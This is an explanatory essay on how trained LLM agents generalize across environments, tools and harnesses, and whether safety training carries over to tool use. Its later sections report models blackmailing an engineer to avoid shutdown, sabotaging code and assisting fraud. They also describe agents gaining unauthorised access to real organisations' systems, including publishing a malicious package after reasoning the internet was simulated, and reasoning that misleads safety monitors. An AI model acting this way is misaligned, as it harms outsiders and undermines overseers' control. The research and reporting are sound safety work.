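loss ≈ s × (fault rate in deployment − fault rate in training)

GLM-4.7 lost 21.1 points on the telecom tasks when 40% of calls were faulty, or about 0.53 points for each percentage point of faulty calls. If 5% of calls fail in deployment and none failed in training, the estimated loss is 0.53 × 5, or about 2.6 points. The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 5.8 points if we replace 5% with the lowest and highest error rates from the banking test.

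The straight-line assumption is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues varied the fault rate for the small Qwen3 model on retail tasks, where it solved about 64% without faults:

| Faulty calls | Success | Measured loss in points | Loss predicted from the 40% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.2% | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 49.0% | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| 20% | 35.3% | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 21.6% | 42.7 | 42.7 |

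At a 5% fault rate, the measured loss is about twice the prediction. One reason may be the limit of five random faults per task, which reduces the damage at high rates. Tools that stay blocked for a whole task may also add a loss that does not shrink with the fault rate. If GLM-4.7 followed the same curve, its loss at 5% would be about 5.5 points instead of 2.6.

The fault rate in training matters just as much. If 3% of GLM-4.7's calls had failed in training, only the other 2 percentage points would count as observation shift, and the straight-line estimate would fall to 1.1 points. If a model's training environments are undisclosed, only its developer could make this correction.

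## What happens when a trained agent moves to another environment

Researchers who train an agent know which environments it has seen, so they can measure how it does in a new one. In one comparison of five environments, reinforcement learning in a single environment raised the agent's score there by 41 to 51 points on average, and its scores in the other four by about 3. But those environments differ in their tasks, rules and actions as well as their observations. When only the source of the observations changes, for example the search engine behind a search tool, agents do about as well as before.

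### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested every agent in all five. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for an item that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search tool. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld is the household simulation, and BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent moves around and picks up objects. Each score is an average over eight attempts per task, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 7B model's scores were:

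| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Across both models, scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 28 of 40 cases and fell in 12. Much of the 7B model's average gain in other environments comes from tests in BabyAI, where agents trained elsewhere improved by 6 to 13 points. Without those tests, that average falls to 1.7 points.

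Agents handled new tasks in a familiar environment far better than they handled new environments. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training on the easy tasks alone raised the 7B model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld. The agents had therefore learned something general about each environment, but little of it helped in other environments.

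Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, one of the larger transfers, because both environments require search skills. In an example from the paper, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar and gets irrelevant items, while the trained agent searches for the key details and picks the right product. Training in ALFWorld did not teach this skill, and an agent trained there repeated nearly identical searches in SearchQA until it failed.

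### The list of available actions in BabyAI

After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Unlike the other four environments, BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to rely on this list, became worse at long-horizon reasoning, and then failed to choose valid actions where no list was available. The robot in Ghosh and colleagues' zoo has a similar problem, because reading the map always works in training. More on-policy practice in BabyAI would not correct the agent's reliance on the list, because every further run would include it.

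The other scores fit this explanation less well. The same agent did slightly better than the untrained model in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which do not list the actions either. After training in BabyAI, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, but its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. A more direct test would delete the list of actions from BabyAI's replies, or add a list of valid clicks to WebShop's, and change nothing else.

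How much an agent's score fell also depended on its earlier training. When an agent trained in TextCraft was then trained in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. An agent trained first in WebShop and then in BabyAI scored 86.4 in WebShop, almost the same as before the BabyAI training.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight types. In one type, the agent contradicts its earlier work, for example by forgetting results it has already obtained or repeating finished steps. This type made up 4.3% of WebShop failures among agents trained on WebShop and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere also fail more often, so the number of these failures rises even more than their share does. The researchers attribute the increase to the large amount of information the agent has to process. This is some evidence that long, unfamiliar observations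 hurt performance, but it relies on one model's labels, and a long page is harder to keep track of even when its format is familiar.

Other types of failure hardly depended on where the agent had trained. In SearchQA, guessing or inventing an answer instead of looking it up accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. Being too sure of an answer to check it accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting.

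### Adding a second environment

An agent can learn a second environment without losing much of its skill in the first. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments, moving to the second once the model had converged in the first. On average, its score in the first environment fell by 2.0 points during the second stage, and its final score in the second was 2.3 points below that of an agent trained only there. The paper describes the second-stage scores as matching or exceeding those of single-environment training, but they exceeded them in only 5 pairs. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, where the model scored 75.6, compared with 88.8 for the agent trained only on BabyAI.

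Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a random mixture of their tasks. Scores in ALFWorld and SearchQA fell more noticeably over the longer sequences.

Neither result shows that the agents could handle an environment they had never seen. After training in one environment, the 7B model scored on average 3.4 points higher than the untrained model in the other four, and after training in two, it scored 3.8 points higher in the other three. Adding the second environment therefore did little to improve performance in environments the model hadn't trained in. The order of training sometimes mattered more. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA, rather than after it, raised the TextCraft score by 15.6 points and the ALFWorld score by 10.0, which the researchers attribute to moving from an easy environment to a hard one.

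### Why observations alone do not explain the gap

When an agent moves from BabyAI to WebShop, the request describes a product instead of an object in a grid. The agent searches and clicks instead of turning and moving, needs some knowledge of consumer goods, and receives long web pages as replies. Both the task term and the environment term therefore change, and one score per environment cannot separate their effects. Xi and colleagues link weak transfer to changes in background knowledge as well as in observations and actions.

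A single reply can also combine several of these differences. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens." The text is easy to read, but an agent that doesn't know the valid commands can't learn from it what to try next. Xi and colleagues give this as one reason agents trained in other environments do badly in ALFWorld.

The gap between 41.5 and 3.4 points mostly reflects gains that did not carry over, rather than a drop below the untrained model's performance. Part of what an agent learns in ALFWorld, such as the exact form of its commands, has no use in WebShop.

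More of the benefit carries over when the tool stays the same and only the subject changes. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems only. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 5.6% to 51.1%, and its average on three sets of more general questions, in subjects such as physics and biology, rose from 38.7% to 53.2%. The gain outside mathematics was about a third of the gain within it. In Xi and colleagues' study, the 7B model's gain in new environments was only a twelfth of its gain in the environment it trained in.

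The comparison is rough because at least one of the general sets also contains mathematics questions. Also, before training, the model scored lower on the general sets with the interpreter (38.7%) than without it (44.7%), so part of the gain came from correcting its clumsy use of the tool. Still, the result suggests that a new subject is less of an obstacle than a new set of actions and replies.

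### The same questions with another search engine

Search agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers can replace the search engine while the questions, the prompt and the form of the search call stay the same. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with each of three engines over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. BM25 matches words. E5 compares numerical representations of meaning, and the researchers used both a fast approximate version and an exact one. They then tested each agent with all three engines and with Google, on 512 questions from three sets. The averages over the three sets, in percent, were:

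| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | E5, approximate | E5, exact | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 45.0 |
| E5, approximate | 26.9 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 48.8 |
| E5, exact | 29.1 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 48.5 |

Agents did no better with the engine they trained with. In the first three test columns, the agent trained with the engine being tested scored 1.0 point lower on average than the other two. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of a score on 512 questions is about 2 points. One of the three sets, graduate-level science questions, is also a weak test, because scores on it stayed between 27% and 33% with every engine.

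All three agents improved by 16 to 20 points with Google, although none had trained with it. Google finds facts that the Wikipedia engines miss, so the agents could have improved even if they used its results less well than an agent trained on them would have.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, provide that comparison. They trained some agents with live Google results and others with results that a language model had made up. All the agents then used live Google in the test. The scores are averages over seven question sets. Without training, Qwen2.5-3B-Base scored 8.8%, and after training with Google it scored 32.8%. After training with simulated results, it scored:

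| Model that wrote the search results | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to imitate a search engine | 29.4 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Fine-tuned on real search results | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.5 |

Training with even the weakest simulator gave the agent 86% of the improvement that training with Google did. Fine-tuning the simulator added 1 to 3 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this gain to a gap between the prompted simulators' results and real ones, so the gain is a rough estimate of how much unrealistic training observations reduce performance. Fine-tuning also changed how well the simulator could produce useful or misleading results on request, so realism may not account for the whole gain.

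Agents from two model families scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher when trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator than when trained with Google, in all six comparisons. But Sun and colleagues gradually increased the share of misleading results during simulator training, which they could not do with Google. When they kept that share at one half throughout, the 3B agent scored 32.6%, practically the same as when trained with Google. The simulator also had the correct answer in its prompt. Sun and colleagues tested every agent only with Google, so the study compares training methods and does not show how an agent's score changes when it moves from simulated to real results.

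Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, likewise trained agents on a stored snapshot of the web and tested them with live search. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent averaged 66.0% on seven question sets, matching or exceeding earlier systems with up to 7 billion parameters. This is further evidence that agents can move from stored to live results, but without a score on the snapshot, we can't tell how much performance changed.

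### What a poor search engine teaches

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, varied the documents instead of the engine. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use lacks 295,331 documents that common question sets rely on. Zhao and colleagues added them, trained Qwen3-8B on each version with four reinforcement learning methods, and tested every agent on both. The average scores over the four methods were:

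| Trained on | Tested on the incomplete copy | Tested on the completed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete copy | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Completed copy | 38.4 | 47.6 |

Agents trained on the completed copy lost 9.2 points when they moved to the incomplete one. The loss comes from the missing documents rather than from unfamiliar results, since agents trained on the incomplete copy did even worse there.

The choice of training documents also changed scores on the completed copy by 4.1 points. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had no findable answer in the incomplete copy. With one of the methods, the model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory, and was rewarded for it. Without the unanswerable questions, the two sets of training documents gave scores within about 1 point of each other. Most of the harm therefore came from rewarding the agent for guessing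 when a search found nothing useful, and almost none came from practicing with a different collection of documents.

Jin and colleagues tested an extreme case, an engine that returned random passages. The agent soon stopped searching and scored 24.1% on average, compared with 43.0% for an agent that trained and tested with exact E5. Such an agent would probably not search with a good engine either, so that engine's replies would never enter its context. Its trouble in deployment would then come from a habit learned in training.

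Agents suffer small losses with new search engines and large losses with faulty tools. A new engine mostly changes the content of the reply, so the agent still has to read some passages and then either answer or search again, as it did in training. A timeout or a missing field often requires a different next step.

### A different harness

A new harness may change the names of the tools, the format of calls and replies, the instructions and the limits on a run. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, that learned in a harness called ZeroClaw through SFT and then reinforcement learning. The same benchmark, ClawEval, then tested it in ZeroClaw and in two harnesses that it had not trained in. The success rates, in percent, were:

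| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training only in ZeroClaw raised the success rate by 13.5 points in that harness but by 3.3 and 4.6 points in the other two, about a third and a quarter of the gains from training in all three. The untrained model also did far worse in OpenClaw and Codex than in ZeroClaw, so most of the gap between 46.0% and 14.7% existed before training.

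*Harness-S* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The agent did better than those trained by other methods when all of them moved to two unfamiliar harnesses, but it scored lower in both than in its own harness.

Some of these failures occur before the agent has read anything new. *Orchard* (2026) tested Scale-SWE, a coding model trained in a single harness, and found that it produced invalid output in all the others. An agent that cannot write a valid call fails because of the action format, whatever the tools return. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately scores abilities such as reading observations, handling the interface and recovering from errors, and finds that training in many harnesses strengthens such abilities.

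On-policy training seems to help agents work in a new harness. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in a harness that neither had trained in. The version trained by reinforcement learning submitted valid solutions in 83.9% of cases, and the SFT version in 17.7%. This comparison resembles one column of the two-by-two test. However, a valid solution isn't necessarily a good one, and the reinforcement learning version may submit more of them only because it handles the format better.

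Changing a single number in the harness can affect an agent's performance more than switching to a new search engine. Zhao and colleagues changed only the maximum number of tool-call turns, which the agent cannot know in advance because the prompt does not state it. The table shows scores for two of their training methods.

| Method | Limit in training | Score with the same limit | Score with a limit of 4 |
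|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 4 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Search-R1 | 8 | 44.3 | 21.0 |
| Search-R1 | 32 | 43.3 | 22.1 |
| GiGPO | 8 | 43.4 | 43.4 |

With a limit of 8, the Search-R1 agent used 4.0 turns on average and the GiGPO agent 1.4. A limit of 4 therefore probably cut off many of the Search-R1 agent's runs before it could answer, but rarely affected the GiGPO agent. The Search-R1 agent read no unfamiliar passages, but it lost 23 points because it had learned to take more turns than the new harness allowed. Raising the limit did not harm the Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 4, which scored between 49.3 and 49.6 with limits of up to 32.

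### Earlier results from games

Researchers saw this problem in game-playing agents before language-model agents existed. In the 2018 CoinRun experiments, agents learned a platform game entirely from their own play on a fixed set of levels. They did poorly on new levels until the training set included thousands of levels. Work on observational overfitting in 2019 examined one cause by keeping a game's rules fixed and changing only what the agent saw. Agents had learned to act on image features that correlated with progress during training but were irrelevant to the game.

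The language-model results partly match this. Learning from its own actions doesn't prepare an agent for a new environment, and the list of actions in BabyAI may have become the same kind of misleading cue. But language models need far less variety to handle new tasks within an environment. Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 80.9 on separate TextCraft test tasks after training on only 444 tasks. Pretraining is a likely reason, since a language model can already read the replies it gets, while the CoinRun agents had to learn to interpret images from the training levels alone.

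## Whether trained conduct holds when the content comes from a tool

An agent that handles an unfamiliar tool reply well may still do something it shouldn't. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, report honestly and stay within the task the user set, and much of this training has used chats without tools. Models refuse less often once they can search or use tools, but one experiment found the same refusal rate when the tool returned nothing new. Some other safety training carries over well from chats to agents.

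### How skill and restraint come apart

An agent's skill and restraint both depend on the history, but developers often train them on different histories. Reinforcement learning on tasks gives the agent thousands of tool replies and rewards it for success. In safety training, a user typically asks for something harmful and the model declines, without any tool use. A strange tool reply may therefore resemble something from task training but nothing from safety training. Task rewards can also ignore restraint. If the reward depends only on which files were deleted, an agent that deletes them without asking gets the same reward as one that asks first.

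Take an action that the agent ought not to perform. Let c be the probability that it is able to carry the action out, and r the probability that it holds back. If the two are independent, the probability of harm is

c × (1 − r)

With c = 0.90 and r = 0.95, the probability of harm is 4.5%. If a new kind of tool reply lowered c to 0.88 and r to 0.60, that probability would rise to 35.2%, almost eight times as high, while task success on a benchmark would fall by only about 2 points. If the reply confused the agent, so that c fell to 0.30 with r still at 0.60, the probability of harm would be only 12%. Training an agent to recover from odd replies improves its task performance, but it also makes any lapse in restraint more dangerous.

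*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measures skill and restraint in models inside harnesses built for scientific research. It compares each model in a harness with the same model on its own, measuring skill by accuracy on graduate-level science questions and restraint by the success rate of harmful requests. Harmful requests succeeded more often in some harnesses that made the model more accurate and in some that made it less accurate. With one model, a harness called DrugAgent lowered accuracy by 34 points and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 points. A harness alters the instructions and the control loop as well as the tool replies, so the results show that skill and restraint can change separately, but not which alteration was responsible.

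In the same paper, GPT-6-Luna on its own gave harmful help in 2.7% of cases but explicitly refused in only 46.0%, so about half its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. A fall in refusals can therefore overstate the rise in harm. For agents, refusal rates can also miss harm done through a tool call rather than in an answer. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) distinguishes chat safety, which usually means refusing requests, from agent safety, which concerns harmful actions the model takes itself.

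### Refusals with search and other tools

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared how often GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters refused harmful requests with and without search tools. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in two benchmarks, averaged over the five models. The web rows come from one of the study's two web agents.

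| Setting | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 97 | 84 |
| Wikipedia search | 80 | 63 |
| Wikipedia search with safety instructions | 85 | 72 |
| Web search | 78 | 61 |
| Web search with safety instructions | 86 | 70 |

The safety instructions, which told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards, recovered part of the loss.

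In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a single document from a single query caused most of the drop in safety, and four rounds of search with ten documents each added little to it. The relevance of the documents also made little difference. When the researchers improved the queries so that the search found 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8%, the agent was about as safe as before, or slightly safer.

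Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens safety. But their search agents, unlike the plain models, also received instructions to find information and answer with it. The researchers suggest that such instructions may outweigh safety training, and the design can't separate the two causes. An, Zhang and Dredze, in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that even a safe model reading safe documents can produce unsafe text. Harmful content in the documents therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

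*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) varies the content of the reply directly. It tested eleven models that can read images on harmful requests that each came with a picture. The models could zoom in, read text in the image, label its contents or run code on it. With these tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, from about 32% to 38%. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

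The researchers then gave models only the zoom tool, in two versions. One worked normally, and the other returned the original picture unchanged. The models failed to refuse in 34.0% of cases with the working version and 34.2% with the other. The second version showed the model nothing it had not already seen, so new content can't explain the failures in that condition. But the test covers only one tool, which returns images, and a long page of text could have a different effect.

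Takehi and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the prompts had caused the difference. They tested five proprietary models with and without tools, using both a short prompt and a structured one. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with the short prompt and 4.2 points with the structured one, while the style of prompt alone changed it by at most half a point.

The paper's own explanation is that the harmful request gets lost among the tool outputs. In cases that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose. This is weak evidence, because a model that is going to refuse has little reason to call a tool, so refusing may explain the low number of calls rather than the reverse. A better test was to repeat the original request and picture just before the final answer. This lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, less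 than the 17.7% by which tool use had raised it.

Tools changed how even successful refusals began. Without tools, 55.6% began with a direct refusal and 25.8% with a safety concern. With tools, 52.3% began by describing the image. The models seem to have started reporting what the tools showed before considering whether to help.

Much of this loss belongs to the decomposition's task term, because the tools and their instructions are part of the initial prompt. If safety training included no tools, making the environment return exactly the replies seen in training would not remove this loss.

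Retrieved text can also make models refuse more often. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that models refused harmless requests when the documents they consulted included harmful passages. The effect depended on the amount of harmful text, its arrangement and the model tested. A developer who checks only whether tool content stops a model from refusing harmful requests would therefore miss these unnecessary refusals.

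### Safety training from chats to agents

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training with ordinary chats made these models behave well in chat-like tests, but not in agentic ones. This shows that conduct can fail to transfer from chats to agentic tasks. However, the agentic tests differed from the chats in their instructions, available actions and length as well as their observations, so the study doesn't establish that tool replies caused the failure.

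Anthropic found a similar gap in a released model family. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Nearly all of these models' harmlessness training data consisted of chats without tool calls. The researchers conclude that in situations that safety training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, a small change that did not require any change to the tool replies.

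They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rates were:

| Additional training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 | about 3% |
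| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative because the trained conduct carries over even though the task, the actions and the observations all change. In those chats a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice without tools, while in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself, reads emails and acts through tools. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the model's values. Copying good actions taught the model little that it could apply elsewhere, and the conduct seems to have carried over because of the explanations.

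A model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still generalize poorly. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

They also tried adding tools to the chats used in reinforcement learning for safety. They kept the user's harmful request the same, but added descriptions of tools that were of no use for it and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Models trained partly on these chats improved faster on the agentic tests. They call the effect substantial in the summary of the work, but small but significant in the section on the experiment. None of these conversations needed a tool reply, so the improvement did not come from practice with a wider range of observations.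 The changed system prompts may account for part of it.

A third approach trains the model on documents before it learns to chat. Training on a large set of texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the environments in that stage also targeted harmlessness, so the result is weaker evidence that the benefit would last through months of training on coding tasks. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) also reports that training on documents about a model's intended values substantially reduces misconduct by agents.

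OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result with a related method. Researchers trained one version of a model on documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two versions scored about the same on realistic tests with chats and agents. The bad documents did make the model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. The two companies used different models, texts and later training, any of which might explain the different results. OpenAI's result does show that success with documents at one company doesn't guarantee success at another.

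Plaut's study found, as its title states, that safety training persists when developers go on to train an agent for helpfulness. This weighs against the worry that training in tool environments makes agents less restrained, at least where the safety training already covered harmful actions and not just refusals.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published work on anti-scheming training that also supports transfer. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding or altering results. Covert actions became much rarer in environments held out from training, though they did not disappear. Those environments had new tasks and instructions as well as new observations, so the trained conduct held across a broad change.

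But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself lowered the rate of covert action. Some of the improvement could therefore depend on signs of testing in the observations that would be missing in deployment. The BabyAI agent's skill may similarly have depended on a list of available actions in its observations.

Researchers have continued to find failures by testing new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents. Held-out tests cover more than the training data does, but they still include only situations that researchers thought to write.

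### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

Trained conduct had an unplanned test on real systems in 2026. Anthropic regularly gives its models capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 such runs found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. Each prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt limited where the model could look for the hidden text. The models lacked the filters that accompany released versions but had been through their usual safety training.

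| Model | What it encountered | How it interpreted this | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | The company is real but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Security certificates it did not recognise, a system date in 2026, and machines that installed its software | A simulation with a staged date and scripted participants | Continued |
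| An internal research model | Real computers, and later an account with no connection to the exercise | A copy of the whole internet, and later a real system | Stopped |

In the Mythos 5 run, the model harmed outsiders it had not targeted by publishing a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated and never revised that conclusion.

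Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup than a failure of alignment, because the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic revised this view in a longer assessment in September, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. The assessment identified two faults: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but had not yet studied that incident in the same depth.

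Unseen observations are one possible explanation. A date in 2026 is probably later than almost everything in Mythos 5's pretraining data, and the model wrongly took it as evidence that someone had staged the environment. Unlike the agent in the earlier timestamp example, it did not ignore the new date.

But Anthropic also showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the outputs, and something else in the history misled it. That history contained both the false statement in the prompt and many hours of the model's own reasoning. Showing the outputs alone removes both, so this test can't distinguish between their effects.

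The false statement partly explains the early mistakes. Suppose the prompt leads a model to put the chance of a real system at 1 in 1,000. If it then sees two independent signs, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds become 25 to 999, or a chance of about 2.4%. A third such sign raises it to 11%. The agent can still reasonably conclude that it is probably in a simulation, but that doesn't settle whether it should keep acting. In the earlier example of deleting database tables, acting blindly was worth the risk only if the chance of a live system was below about 1%, and two signs raise it above that.

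The prompt explains less of Mythos 5's later behavior. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times in the original run, the model had responded to signs of the real internet by reasoning that its next step would work either way.

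The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require an accidentally open connection, though Anthropic had yet to complete its analysis of the incident.

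Comparing models in the same situation gives further evidence for a trained tendency. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 challenge in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Because the setup was the same, the gap must come from the models. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it is hard to tell how often they would take such actions on real systems.

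In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments in which cheating had earned rewards or could have. In simulated tests, where another language model wrote all the tool replies, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Rewarding an agent for cheating in one set of environments can therefore produce reckless conduct in different ones. This is the reverse of the problem with chat-based safety training, where good conduct fails to spread.

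This does not prove that flawed environments caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause. It did find biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the behaviour did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding environments for alignment training reduced the behaviour in a held-out test. Perhaps training failed to remove this tendency from Mythos 5 rather than teaching it.

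The best explanation differs by model. For Mythos 5, it is a tendency to press on, because clearer evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but was mistaken about whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so a prompt that set out the scope might have prevented much of the harm. The research model stopped on its own once it judged the target to be real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. The unfamiliarity of the tool replies does not seem to be the main cause for any of the three.

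The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since the same outside partner had built all the tests. That explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they behaved differently from one another once they were there.

Anthropic now advises its partners to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. For example, an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the connection works. If the prompt instead claims that there is no connection, the first successful request shows that the claim is false and makes it unclear which other parts of the prompt are reliable.

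The model's reasoning can also mislead software meant to catch such behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or severe recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. The student's reasoning misled the teacher in *State-OPD* in much the same way. A monitor that reads only actions and tool replies would avoid this problem, but it would also miss whatever the reasoning accurately reveals.

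### Instructions planted by an adversary

Nobody wrote the tool replies in these incidents to deceive the model, but an adversary can place instructions in a web page, file or email that an agent is likely to read. The agent may then treat those instructions as if they came from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a page as text in the same history, so it has to learn from training that the two differ in authority.

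With ordinary sources, a developer can argue from coverage. If training includes most of the replies that occur in deployment, weighted by how often they occur, the agent will seldom meet one that it handles badly. The argument concerns an average:

average loss = Σ E′(o | h, a) · ℓ(h, o)

where the sum runs over possible replies o, and ℓ(h, o) is the expected loss after the agent reads o. An adversary who controls the reply can choose the one with the highest loss, so the average gives way to a maximum:

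worst loss = max ℓ(h, o)

If an agent misbehaves after reading one page in 10,000, and pages arrive at random, it will go wrong about once in 10,000 readings. But an attacker who finds one of the bad pages can show it to the agent every time. More training data might reduce the bad pages to one in a million, but an attacker who found one could still use it every time.

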